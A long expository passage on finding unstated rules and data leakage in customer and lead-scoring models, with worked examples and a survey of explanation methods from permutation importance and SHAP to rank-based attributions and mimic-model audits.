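Another leak is in a public dataset, *Bank Marketing* (2012), which Moro, Rita and Cortez published in the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It records telephone campaigns in which a Portuguese bank sold term deposits, savings that a customer leaves with the bank for a fixed period. The task is to predict which clients will subscribe. Of the several versions, the older full one has 45,211 records, and a newer one has 41,188, dated from May 2008 to November 2010.

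One feature is the length of the last call in seconds. Interested people presumably stay on the phone longer, so a model that receives this feature will tend to score long calls highly. The notes to the newer version point out that a call of zero seconds always goes with a "no", and that the bank doesn't know the length before the call and already knows the outcome once the call is over. They recommend discarding the feature from any model meant to be realistic.

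The builders have to remove call length and train the model again, rather than keep the feature and enter the same value for every new client. Suppose retired clients buy more often because they are willing to talk for longer. A model trained with call length can attribute their purchases to the long calls and give retirement no weight. When the bank then enters the same length for everyone, retired clients lose their advantage in the ranking, although they are still the better people to call.

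Some other features are legitimate only for rankings made at certain times. The data include the month and day of the week of the last call, and the number of times the bank contacted the client during the campaign, including that call. A bank has none of these when it ranks all its clients before a campaign begins, but it has all three if it ranks them again just before each call.

The way the bank's data record missing history could also create a rule by accident. One feature gives the number of days since the bank last contacted the client in an earlier campaign. For clients with no earlier contact, the older version of the data uses −1 and the newer one uses 999. A logistic regression that treats this feature as an ordinary number would treat such clients much like people contacted yesterday in the older version, and like people contacted almost three years ago in the newer one. A decision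 tree can avoid this problem because a single split can separate either code from the real values.

The leak through call length follows from the feature's definition, and the notes disclose it, which makes it the best documented of the leakage cases. The published data show what would go wrong if someone ranked clients with a model that used call length, but they don't show that the bank ever did so.

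### What a published lead score relied on

The study by González-Flores and colleagues gives enough detail to ask the same question of each important feature in a recent lead score. Their model was meant to tell sellers at a software company which leads to deal with first. The company needs such a score when a lead arrives, before anyone has spent time on it. The article names seven features that contributed most to the predictions:

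| Feature | What it records | Known when a lead arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead source | The marketing activity that the lead came from | Yes |
| Reason for status | Why the lead has its current status | Doubtful, because staff may enter it when they accept or reject the lead |
| Lead classification | A category for the lead | Depends on who assigns it and when |
| Product | The product concerned | Often, if the lead asked about one |
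| Number of responses | Interactions with the company | Only in part, because the stored total may include later ones |
| Account type | Commercial, educational or research customer | Usually |
| Interest level | How committed the lead is to buying | Probably only after someone has spoken to the lead |

Lead source and account type are the only two features that raise little doubt. Number of responses has the same weakness as IBM's websites, because the company has a value for it from the beginning, but that value changes. A lead will probably have more conversations after staff qualify it, and the total would include them when the data is exported.

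The order of importance in such a list may also be less stable than it appears. In a lecture summarised in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science Course Week 12* (2012), Perlich warned that slightly different data would give a different decision tree, and so a different conclusion. She called the confidence people draw from such trees an "illusion of understanding".

Other fields might be worse than these seven. The cleaned data had 22 fields, and the article's table of outliers also lists 22 variables, including "sales stage" and "won opportunity". If the model received these two as inputs, it was using data on how far a lead had got in the sales process to predict whether the lead would enter it.

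The results fit this suspicion. Even the simpler logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.9775, close to the boosted trees' 0.9891, as one would expect if one or two fields nearly revealed the answer. Another possible explanation is that staff qualified leads by a consistent policy, such as accepting nearly everyone from certain sources, and the models learned that policy from legitimate features. They would then predict the staff's decisions very well but add little to them.

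In the table of outliers, the method flagged 11.84 per cent of the values of "qualified opportunity". This is the share of leads that staff had qualified, because the method treats every "yes" as an outlier when most values are "no". By the same reasoning, only 0.92 per cent of leads were won. If every won lead had been qualified first, about one in thirteen qualified leads became a sale, though some may still have been open. The article reports that "won opportunity" was not particularly highly correlated with any variable it examined. The score may therefore predict well whether staff will qualify a lead but poorly whether the lead will buy.

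González-Flores and colleagues did not report a leak. The evidence for one is the field names, the near-perfect results and the table of variables. A log of changes to the company's customer database could settle the question by showing whether staff usually entered the reason for status on the day they qualified or rejected a lead. The test in the article cannot settle it, because the records were split at random and the test leads had the same fields, filled in at the same stage. In one passage, the researchers also praise the classifier for distinguishing "survivors and non-survivors", a phrase that seems to come from another analysis, so their description of the method should be read with some caution.

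It is also too early to answer the question from sales figures. The company had only just connected the model to its customer database when the article appeared, and a sale there takes about three months. The article concludes that such models can significantly improve conversion, but it reports no conversion results for this model.

### A lender that left out sensitive attributes

A company can delete a leaked field once it finds one, but it may not know which field to delete when the problem is a proxy. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared credit-scoring models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2 per cent. The models did not use sensitive attributes. Alcarva checked how they treated an ethnic and socioeconomic group that the paper describes as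 marginalised.

The main measure was the disparate-impact ratio, which is normally defined as

approval rate in the disadvantaged group / approval rate among other applicants

A ratio of 1 means both groups have the same chance of a loan. Under a common rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The logistic regression had a ratio of 0.67 and the neural network 0.58. If the lender approved 60 per cent of other applicants, it would approve about 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group with the first model and 35 per cent with the second.

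The neural network predicted default better than the logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, so a lender choosing by AUC alone would have picked the model with the larger gap. The logistic regression also had a gap, even though people can read the model. A list of its weights would contain no entry for the group.

The unstated rule here is that members of one group tend to score lower. Comparing outcomes by group revealed it, but that requires knowing who belongs to the group. A lender that deletes this information from all its records, not only from the model's inputs, can no longer make the comparison. The comparison also does not identify which features produce the gap. Some presumably act as proxies for the group, but finding them would take a separate analysis.

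Approval rates can differ between groups because one group defaults more often. Alcarva's second measure, the equal-opportunity difference, is usually calculated in lending only for people who repay. Under that definition, the logistic regression's value of −0.165 means that its approval rate for people who repay was 16.5 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group than outside it.

This is stronger evidence that the model turns away good customers, but it doesn't prove that any feature is illegitimate. A model gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded facts, and in a group with more defaults, good payers will more often have records like those of defaulters.

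France's banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), similarly holds that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because discrimination involves a judgement about norms and context. ACPR adds that customer protection in finance often means a company refrains from selling or lending, whereas the EU's AI Act places more emphasis on the risk of excluding people. The same refusal can therefore look like protection under financial rules and exclusion under the AI Act.

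Alcarva's attempts to reduce the gap also show that much of it was not needed to predict default about as well. Reweighing gives some training cases more influence, so that group membership and default are no longer associated in the weighted data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points (0.011). Adversarial debiasing trains the model alongside a second one that predicts the group from the first model's output, and penalises the first when those predictions are right. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, which is still above that of the original logistic regression.

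The figures come from a single lender, and a ratio depends on the lender's cut-off as well as on the model. If the lender approved everyone, the ratio would be 1 whatever the scores. Because of selective labels, the data presumably also contain little information about applicants the lender had already turned down. The preprint dates from July 2026, and a peer-reviewed version has since appeared in the journal *Risks*.

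### How common such rules are

Case reports cannot show what share of customer scores contain a bad rule, because companies have little reason to publish their failures and can fix them quietly. Siegel and Albert changed Bob's name, and he saw no failure to report. The Portuguese bank's data are known because researchers released them.

The published cases probably also over-represent rules that look absurd, because harmful rules that match a company's expectations are the least likely to be reported. An analyst who sees the rule "People who buy nothing else will buy jewellery" will investigate it. A model that favours mid-size retailers because sellers call them would not attract the same attention, since the sales team already believes that retailers are the best leads.

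Surveys of research and public code give larger numbers, but for a different population. Apicella and colleagues cite an automated search that detected leakage in about 30 per cent of 100,000 publicly available programs. They caution that the search may have counted some legitimate programs as faulty, because it examined only the code and not what each program was for. It could also have missed the IBM leak, since code that reads a website looks the same whether the page dates from 2006 or 2010. Many public programs are also exercises or experiments that no company uses to rank anyone. Estimating how common bad rules are in customer scoring would require examining a sample of models in actual use, chosen without regard to whether anyone suspected a problem.

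## Inspecting the model: what each input does to a score and to a place in the ranking

An analyst can find out what a trained model rewards by changing its inputs and watching the scores. Most inspection methods work this way, but they differ in which inputs the analyst changes, for how many leads, and whether the analyst measures the accuracy of the whole model, the score of one lead or the order of the list.

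The earlier example of 400 leads makes a good test case, because it contains one rule worth finding. Suppose training has finished and the model scores each group at its actual rate of buying:

| | No visit to price page | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Small company | 10% | 40% |
| Large company | 20% | 5% |

The rule is that a visit raises the score of a small company and lowers the score of a large one.

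### Which features the whole model relies on

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions get when one feature is replaced with noise. The analyst calculates the AUC on test data, shuffles that feature's values among the leads, and calculates the AUC again. The drop in AUC is the feature's importance. Analysts usually average over several shuffles, since any single one may be unusual.

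In the example, the AUC starts at 0.736. Shuffling the visits lowers it to 0.551 on average, and shuffling company size lowers it to 0.500, which is no better than chance. The importance of each feature is the drop in AUC, which is 0.185 for visits and 0.236 for size. These figures do not show whether a visit raises or lowers a lead's score, or that the effect of a visit depends on company size. They also don't show whether a feature is legitimate. In a model of the Portuguese bank's campaign, call length would probably have a high importance, and so would a sound criterion.

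Overlapping features make the figures harder to interpret. For example, most of the earlier 200 leads had both asked for a demonstration and attended a trade fair, or had done neither. A model that scores each group at its real rate has an AUC of 0.723.

| What the analyst does | AUC | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles demonstration requests | 0.652 | 0.071 |
| Shuffles trade fair attendance | 0.652 | 0.071 |
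| Shuffles both | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| Deletes demonstration requests and retrains | 0.702 | 0.021 |

The first two rows alone understate how much the model relies on the pair, because each feature partly substitutes for the other. If ten features overlapped, each could look negligible even though together they determined the ranking. Shuffling related features as a group avoids this problem. The last row shows that deleting a feature and retraining would reduce performance much less than the feature's importance suggests.

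### How the score changes with one feature

Partial dependence shows the direction of an effect. The analyst gives every lead the same value of one feature, leaves everything else as it was, and averages the scores. With *n* leads and a model *f*, the partial dependence at the value *v* is

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*v*, other features of lead *i*)

where the sum runs over all the leads. Repeating this for different values of *v* gives a curve.

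A visit to the price page adds 30 points to a small company's score and takes 15 points off a large one's. The average effect doesn't show this difference. If all 400 leads had visited the page, the average score would be 22.5 per cent, and if none had, it would be 15 per cent, so a visit appears to add 7.5 points. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each lead, would show half the lines rising and half falling.

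Partial dependence can also mislead when features are correlated, because it includes leads that could hardly exist. Suppose a third of leads are companies with 10 staff, a third have 100 and a third have 1,000, and larger companies ask for more software licences. The scores below are invented:

| Staff | Licences they really request | Change in score over that range | Score if set to 1 licence | Score if set to 1,000 licences |
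|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–10 | +2 points | 5% | 80% |
| 100 | 10–100 | +3 points | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100–1,000 | +1 point | 15% | 21% |

The partial dependence rises from 10 to 47 per cent, mostly because the model scores a ten-person company that wants 1,000 licences at 80 per cent. The training data contained no such company, so nothing in training corrected that score. Permutation importance has the same weakness, since shuffling the licence column creates the same implausible leads.

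Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these cases. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals and, in each interval, uses only the leads whose real values fall there. The analyst scores each of those leads with the feature set to the upper end of the interval and again with it set to the lower end, then subtracts the second score from the first. To draw the curve, the analyst averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. In the example, the curve rises by 2, 3 and 1 points, or 6 in total, compared with 37 for partial dependence.

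The 6 points do not describe what would happen to any single company, because each part of the curve comes from different companies. ALE also averages within each interval, so it can hide opposite effects just as partial dependence does.

### Dividing one score among its features

A salesperson usually wants to know why one particular lead has a high score. Suppose a model gives a lead 10 per cent if it has only visited the price page, 15 per cent if it has only a senior contact, 40 per cent if it has both signals, and 5 per cent if it has neither. Explaining the score of a lead with both means dividing the rise of 35 percentage points between the two signals.

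Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. According to *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022), Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought them into machine learning by treating the features as players. Each feature gets the average amount it adds to the score, over every order in which the features could join:

| Order | Visit adds | Contact adds |
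|---|---|---|
| Visit first | 5 | 30 |
| Contact first | 25 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 20 |

The visit gets 15 points and the contact 20. With *n* features, each feature's points are a weighted sum of what it adds to every possible set *S* of the other features. The weight for each set is |*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!, the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before the feature being scored.

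Shapley values are appealing partly because they are the only way to divide a difference in score among features that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole difference, a feature that never changes the score gets nothing, two features with the same effect get the same share, and the shares for a sum of models equal the sum of the shares for each model. The last condition is convenient for boosted trees, whose output on the log-odds scale is a sum over many trees.

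The division into 15 and 20 hides most of what happened. By itself, the visit adds 5 points and the contact adds 10, so if the signals worked separately, the lead would stand at 20 per cent. The other 20 points appear only when both signals are present, and the Shapley calculation gives half of them to each. A quite different model has the same Shapley values:

| Signals | First model | Second model |
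|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Visit only | 10% | 20% |
| Contact only | 15% | 25% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

In the second model, the signals add up. A salesperson who saw "visit 15, contact 20" could not tell which model produced it, so would not know whether a lead with only a visit scores 10 or 20 per cent. Extended versions of the method report interactions separately. For the first model, they would give 5 points to the visit, 10 to the contact and 20 to the combination.

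Unstated rules in boosted trees tend to involve combinations of inputs. In the example of 400 leads, large companies that did not visit the price page score 20 per cent, which is above average, while those that did visit score 5 per cent, 13.75 points below average. The Shapley values for a large company that visited are −11.9 points for size and −1.9 for the visit, so a manager would wrongly conclude that it ranks low because it is large.

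The result also depends on the values that replace a removed feature. A model needs a value for every input, so the analyst fills the gap with values from other leads, called background data. If every background lead had a senior contact, the comparison would start at 15 per cent, the contact would get 0 points and the visit would get 25. An attribution is therefore incomplete without a description of the background leads.

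The number of feature sets doubles with each new feature, so software usually approximates Shapley values. The best-known method is SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017. It has a general version that samples altered inputs and a faster version for decision trees that uses their structure. When features are correlated, filling in values from other leads can again create implausible cases.

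SHAP values describe a particular model, and another model fitted to the same data may have different ones. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* compares four models fitted to the Boston housing dataset. Three of them captured the relationship well, but SHAP still gave meaningfully different importances for each model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, presents a theorem that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. A ranking is faithful if it reflects what a given model learned, stable if it is the same for every model from the same training procedure, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order.

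In the trade fair example, a faithful ranking of the features puts demonstration requests first for one of the two equally good models and the fair first for the other, so the ranking isn't stable. A single ranking for both models has to be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied. For an audit of the model in use, faithfulness to that model matters most, but a company that retrains every month should expect the reasons to change even if its customers stay the same.

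### Small local models and smallest changes

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, approximates the model near one case. The analyst creates many altered copies of a lead and has the model score them. The analyst then fits a simple linear model to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

The fit depends heavily on how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the example with two signals, there are only four possible leads. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives 15 points to the visit and 20 to the contact, the same as the Shapley values. If the lead with neither signal counts for almost nothing because it is furthest away, the fit gives 25 and 30, the amounts a lead with both signals would lose if the visit or the contact disappeared. Both are reasonable answers to different questions.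 More generally, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* that the sampling version of SHAP is equivalent to LIME with a different weighting.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would alter the result. Suppose the sales team calls every lead with a score of at least 12 per cent. The lead with both signals would score 15 per cent without the visit and still get a call, but it would score 10 per cent without the senior contact and miss out. Losing the contact is therefore the smallest change that would take it off the call list. The Shapley values of 15 and 20 barely reflect this difference.

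Finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance, so someone has to decide whether 50 more employees is a bigger change than one more page visit. Different choices give different counterfactuals, and a lead near the threshold may have dozens. Advice to a customer should include only changes the customer could make, but an audit doesn't need that restriction. If a lead drops off the call list when only its region code changes, the model uses the region code, at least for that lead. If the result stays the same, the model may still be using region through a proxy such as the telephone prefix.

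### Why explaining a score does not explain a rank

An input can add the same number of points to two leads' scores but affect their ranks differently, because a lead's rank also depends on the other leads' scores. Suppose the top lead scores 80 per cent, the next scores 60, and a visit to the price page accounts for 15 of the top lead's points. Without those points, the top lead would score 65 and still be first. Suppose another lead scores 40 per cent, also with 15 points from a visit, and the lead below it scores 38. Without those points, it would score 25 and fall behind.

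*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) shows that the input with the lowest weight can determine the order at the top of a ranking, even with a formula that anyone can read. In its example, a college scores applicants as 0.4 × school grades + 0.4 × test result + 0.2 × essay. Ranking the applicants by essay alone gives the same top four in the same order. Grades and test results add up to nine for each of the first six applicants, so only the essay separates them. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) approaches the same problem by calculating Shapley-based scores for the parameters of a ranking formula instead of the candidates' features.

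A feature can be essential to every score without affecting the order. In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) built a simple model that ranks job applicants and cuts scores to a tenth of their value for those who lack the minimum requirements. When all the applicants in a list met the requirements, ordinary SHAP still rated this feature as important. It was important to each applicant's score, but it did not put any of them above another.

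### Explaining the place of one lead

Pliatsika and colleagues apply the Shapley calculation to an item's rank, or to whether the item is in the top *k*, instead of to its score. Each time they alter some of the item's features, they put the altered item back into the list and find its new position.

Take the lead with two signals again, and suppose the other six leads in the list have scores of 38, 36, 14, 13, 12 and 11 per cent. The sales team has time to call three:

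| | Score | Place | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 5% | 7th | No |
| Visit only | 10% | 7th | No |
| Contact only | 15% | 3rd | Yes |
| Both | 40% | 1st | Yes |
| Share of the visit | 15 points | 1 place | None |
| Share of the contact | 20 points | 5 places | All |

The visit accounts for almost half of the rise in the score, a sixth of the rise in rank and none of the decision to call. The last column is the relevant one for explaining why this lead is on the team's call list. The explanation can change from one day to the next even if the lead and the model stay the same, because new leads have arrived. An auditor who compares explanations over time should therefore use the same list of leads each time.

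Real rankings show the same effect. Pliatsika and colleagues studied a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by publications in four areas. For Texas A&M, in 34th place, interdisciplinary research contributed most to the score, and theory lowered it. Computer systems research contributed most to its rank, moving the department up 20.8 places from the middle of the list, and theory helped slightly. One reason for the difference is that a few departments with very high scores pull up the average score, so that more than 70 per cent of departments fall below it, but do not move the middle of the ranking in the same way.

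Sales staff may also ask why one lead ranks above another. To answer this, Pliatsika and colleagues use one item as the background for the other, so every altered version is a mixture of the two. In their example, Georgia Tech ranked fifth and Stanford sixth, although Stanford had higher values in three of the four areas. The method attributed Georgia Tech's advantage to its strength in systems. Comparing two leads this way is often more useful to a salesperson than comparing one with an average lead, because nobody is considering calling the average lead.

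Other methods compare pairs of items in particular kinds of model. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* covers models that learn preferences between two items. *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026) splits the gap between two candidates' scores in a recommendation system into contributions from individual features, each with a description of its meaning. The split is straightforward because that system's score is a sum of feature contributions. Boosted trees have no such simple sum when features interact.

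### Explaining a whole list

A sales manager may care less about individual leads than about what orders the list as a whole. Heuss and colleagues hide the same features for every candidate at once, let the model rank the candidates again, and measure how similar the new list is to the original. Their usual measure is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

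Five leads form ten pairs. If two neighbours swap places, nine pairs keep their order and one changes, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The analyst can then use Shapley values to divide this number among the features. *RankSHAP* (2024) likewise starts from the problem that the classical Shapley calculation needs a single number, while a ranking is an ordering.

The two methods explain a list as a whole, but not why a particular lead has its place in it. Explanations of the same list may also disagree. According to the abstract of *RankSHAP*, existing attributions for rankings often correlate weakly or contradict each other.

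Singh and colleagues look for a small set of features that explains the list, and define two criteria for judging it:

validity = τ(ranking from the chosen features alone, original ranking)

completeness = −τ(ranking without the chosen features, original ranking)

A set of features is valid if it is enough to reproduce the list, and complete if the list can't be reproduced without it. In the trade fair example, demonstration requests alone are a fairly valid explanation, because they put most leads in the right order. They are not complete, because trade fair attendance could order the leads almost as well. Validity is enough for an auditor who wants to summarise a ranking, but removing a criterion requires a complete set, because otherwise the remaining features can still reproduce the criterion's effect.

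The researchers tested this on models that rank web pages. For each list, their method added one feature at a time, each time choosing the one that best preserved the order of pairs the earlier features had not explained. On a dataset with 46 features and a model trained on pairs, the five chosen features had an average validity of 0.616. The five features with the highest SHAP values for the top page had an average validity of 0.381, partly because an explanation of the top page does not necessarily explain the rest of the list.

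On a dataset with 136 features, the same method reached a τ of only 0.110 for the pairwise model, and SHAP reached 0.050. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.110 means that about 55 per cent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A list of "top five reasons" can therefore omit most of what determines a ranking. Software that shows such reasons to salespeople would ideally also show how much of the order they reproduce.

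Some models rank text, which has no ready-made columns to shuffle. Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, explain the results of a search query by adding words to it until a simple, readable search formula produces nearly the same order as the complex model. They call the added words the query's intent, as the complex model interprets it. For the query "afghan flag", they imagine one model for which the added words include "war", "soldier" and "conflict", and another for which they include "pole", "mast" and "anthem". The first set would suggest that the model learned from documents written when the war was in the news.

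To choose the words, the method builds a table with a row for each candidate word and a column for each pair of documents. Each cell shows how strongly the word favours the document that the complex model ranked higher. The method then adds whichever word puts the most additional pairs in the same order as the complex model. Some pairs come from further down the list, because general words can fit the top few documents by accident. A company could apply a similar method to a model that scores sellers' notes, and might find that a stock phrase used by one office separates high scores from low ones.

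The method has one version that uses the model's scores and another that needs only the finished ranking. The second version suits companies that buy a ranked list and cannot query the model that produced it.

### Working backwards from a ranking alone

Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, also start from a finished ranking. They assume each score is a weighted sum of visible features plus a fixed bonus for members of hidden groups. An optimisation program then searches for weights, groups and bonuses that reproduce the ranking exactly.

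In one example, a university ranks eight applicants by two test results. The applicant in fourth place has results of 6.0 and 3.2, while the applicant in seventh place did better on both tests, with 6.9 and 4.2. If higher results never count against an applicant, no choice of weights can explain this order, so the fourth applicant must have received a bonus. Weights of 2 and 1, with a bonus of 5 for three of the applicants, reproduce the whole ranking.

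Such clear contradictions become rare as the number of features grows. In the experiments, they were enough to identify about 95 per cent of the candidates with a bonus when there were two features, about 5 per cent with five, and none with eight or more. Without them, the program has to rely on the search itself, which becomes much slower. It did recover the bonuses the researchers planted in their data, but all of those rankings had the form the program assumes.

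A learned customer ranking is usually not a weighted sum with group bonuses. If the program fails to reproduce a vendor's list, the auditor learns only that no weighted sum with the permitted bonuses fits. The auditor also needs to limit the number of groups, because any order is possible if each lead can have its own bonus. The method is best suited to checking a claim such as "we rank by these four criteria and add nothing else".

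Language models can give reasons in words, but those reasons need checking too. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) studies the ranking of products that a customer may buy again, and masks features to test whether the ones a language model cites carry information about the ranking. This can expose a reason that is irrelevant to the task. It is weaker evidence that the model used the reason, since a feature may be informative without having influenced the model's answer.

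### The seller's name in a sales forecast

*Organizational Learning Supported by Machine Learning Models Coupled with General Explanation Methods* (Bohanec, Robnik-Šikonja and Kljajić Borštnar, 2017) describes two early methods that have been used in sales, EXPLAIN and IME. Both divide a prediction among its features. EXPLAIN changes one feature at a time, which makes it fast. IME samples groups of features, much as the Shapley calculation does, and takes longer.

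The choice of method matters when one feature can replace another. Suppose a deal has a 50 per cent chance if the client is an existing customer or comes with a referral, and 10 per cent otherwise. For a client with both advantages, removing either one leaves the chance at 50 per cent, so a method that changes one feature at a time assigns zero to both. The Shapley calculation assigns 20 percentage points to each. Bohanec and colleagues recommend running both methods and using EXPLAIN if the results are similar.

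One demonstration of these methods uses a fictional company with 100 past sales opportunities. Eighty of them were used to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Each record contains the client's authority to buy, the product offered, whether the client is new, the complexity of the sale and the seller's initials. One open deal, with seller RZ, has a predicted chance of a sale of 0.49. Changing only the seller, from RZ to AM, raises the prediction to 0.85.

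The paper describes this as an increase in the likelihood of winning the deal, but the calculation shows only that the model gives a higher score to a record containing "AM". AM's deals may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Suppose 80 per cent of clients who approach the company buy, compared with 40 per cent of those whom it approaches first, whoever the seller is. If the client made the first approach in nine in ten of AM's deals but only two in ten of RZ's, AM wins 76 per cent and RZ wins 48 per cent. A model without a record of who made the first approach will score AM's deals higher, even though giving AM one of RZ's deals would not change its outcome.

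Chance may also contribute. With three sellers, two products and three levels of authority, the 80 training cases average fewer than five per combination. The effect of the seller's name also varies from deal to deal. In another of the paper's examples, with a different product and a more senior client, "AM" makes no difference to the prediction.

Bohanec and colleagues distinguish explanations of a model from explanations of the domain, which would show real causes but are possible only for artificial problems in which someone knows the true relationships. In their companion article, *Explaining machine learning models in sales predictions* (Bohanec, Kljajić Borštnar and Robnik-Šikonja, 2017), they more confidently list the ability to evaluate sellers' actions and suggest sales strategy as a significant advantage of the approach. Such recommendations need evidence from outside the model,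 ideally from deals assigned to sellers at random. A real company also used the two methods in its monthly forecasts, but better forecasts would not show whether changing the seller wins more deals.

The fictional example is still useful for an audit because it shows that the seller's initials can move a deal's odds from below 50 per cent to 85 per cent. A manager would want to know about this unstated rule. Like the retailer rule, it may suit a revenue forecast but not a tool that decides who gets the best deals.

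### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the question and on what the analyst can do with the model:

| Question | Suitable method | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance, with related features shuffled together | Scores for altered leads, and recorded outcomes |
| How does the score change with a feature? | ALE, or partial dependence if features barely overlap; individual lines to find opposite effects | Scores for altered leads, and a sample of real ones |
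| Why does this lead have this score? | Shapley values with interactions, or LIME | Scores for altered leads, and a stated comparison group |
| What would change the decision on this lead? | Counterfactual explanation | Scores for altered leads, and the threshold |
| Why is this lead in this place? | Shapley values on rank or on presence in the top *k* | The same, plus the scores of all other leads |
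| Which features order the list? | Listwise Shapley values, or a set of features tested for validity and completeness | A new ranking of the whole list with features hidden |
| Could these criteria have produced this list? | A search for weights and bonuses | The features and the order only |

A company that buys its scores may be unable to submit invented leads in bulk, but it can sometimes copy a lead's record, change one field and wait for the software to score the copy. A few such pairs can confirm a specific suspicion, such as that the region code affects the score, but they can't show how the whole model works. Checking whether a rule would reappear in another training run takes more access, because someone has to retrain the model.

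If a model has few features, the analyst can skip most of these summaries. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a computer can score and sort them all, and any reversal like the one for large companies will appear in the table. With thirty such features, there are more than a billion combinations, and the analyst has to choose which averages to trust.

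## Rebuilding the score with a model that people can read

Auditors can also find out what raises a customer's score by training a second model to reproduce the score, then studying that model. It has to be flexible enough to match the original closely, but simple enough that people can plot it and read it in full. Additive models are a common compromise.

### A score made of curves

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. For a probability *p* of buying, the score is

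log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = base + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

where h₁(x₁) is the height of the first feature's curve at this lead's value. The term h₁₂ is an extra amount for a pair of features, which an analyst can plot as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case with straight lines and no pairs. A curve can show, for instance, that the score rises with company size up to 200 staff and falls beyond that.

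The pairs matter for unstated rules. In the earlier example of 400 leads, a visit to the price page raised the chance of buying for small companies and lowered it for large ones:

| | Real rate of buying | Curves only | Curves and the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, no visit | 10% | 20.3% | 10% |
| Small company, visit | 40% | 29.7% | 40% |
| Large company, no visit | 20% | 9.7% | 20% |
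| Large company, visit | 5% | 15.3% | 5% |

With only separate curves for size and visits, the model ranks the large companies the wrong way round. With a term for the pair included, it starts from a base of −1.73, then adds or subtracts 0.43 for size, 0.06 for a visit and 0.84 for the combination. A large company that visited gets −1.73 − 0.43 + 0.06 − 0.84 = −2.94, which converts to a probability of 5 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the curve for visits would think that visits hardly mattered.

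The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, builds its curves from boosted trees, working through the features in turn. Thirty features make 435 pairs, so software usually keeps only the pairs with the strongest effect. If the software drops the pair that contains an unstated rule, the plots won't show the rule.

The plots can also be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the heat maps from EBMs and similar models are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found bumps where their curves had no training cases. They plotted the number of cases behind each curve, which lets readers ignore the unsupported parts.

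### Distill-and-Compare

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used additive models to audit scoring models they could not query. Their method needs only a table of past cases with each case's features, score and eventual outcome. A sales database often holds all of this, and the table does not have to be the vendor's training data.

The auditor first puts the score on the same scale as the outcomes by fitting a rising curve that converts it into log-odds. The auditor can skip this step if the score already has a straight-line relationship with the outcomes. A score from the Chicago police, for example, needed the conversion because it was nearly unrelated to the outcome below 350 points but rose steeply with it above that.

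The auditor then trains two additive models on the same cases and features. The mimic model learns to reproduce the black box's scores. With *S* as the score of case *t*, Ŝ as the mimic's prediction and *T* cases in all, its training minimises

(1/*T*) × Σ (*S*(x_t) − Ŝ(x_t))²

The outcome model ignores the scores and learns from what really happened, using log loss. Both have to be the same kind of model because the next step is a subtraction, and there is no obvious way to subtract one random forest from another. For each value of a feature, the auditor calculates

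difference = height of the mimic's curve − height of the outcome model's curve

A positive difference means that the black box gives this value a higher score than the outcomes support.

Small differences may be noise, so the auditor retrains both models on many random parts of the data and measures how much the difference varies. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

difference ± 1.96 × √(Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2 × Cov(mimic, outcome))

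The covariance is included because both models learn from the same samples, so chance can push their curves in the same direction. Each interval applies to a single point on a curve, so across 40 points, about two intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the black box matched the outcomes everywhere.

### Two checks with known answers

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a score whose formula they knew. Other researchers had proposed the score for estimating whether a person stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon. It adds 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if the officers also saw or heard signs of a crime, and 1 point for a bulge in the person's clothing. Tan and colleagues scored 126,457 stops from 2012 and gave the mimic 40 features. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and assigned zero to the other features. This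 was an easy test, because the formula is a simple sum that an additive model can match exactly.

The second test used the Chicago police score, which estimates a person's chance of being involved in a shooting as a victim or an offender. The published data have 16 features, and the police say their model uses eight. The mimic was given all 16, and its curves were flat for the eight unused ones. Those eight, which include race and sex, did help the outcome model make predictions. This test is more realistic than the first, although the correct answer comes from the police department's own statement.

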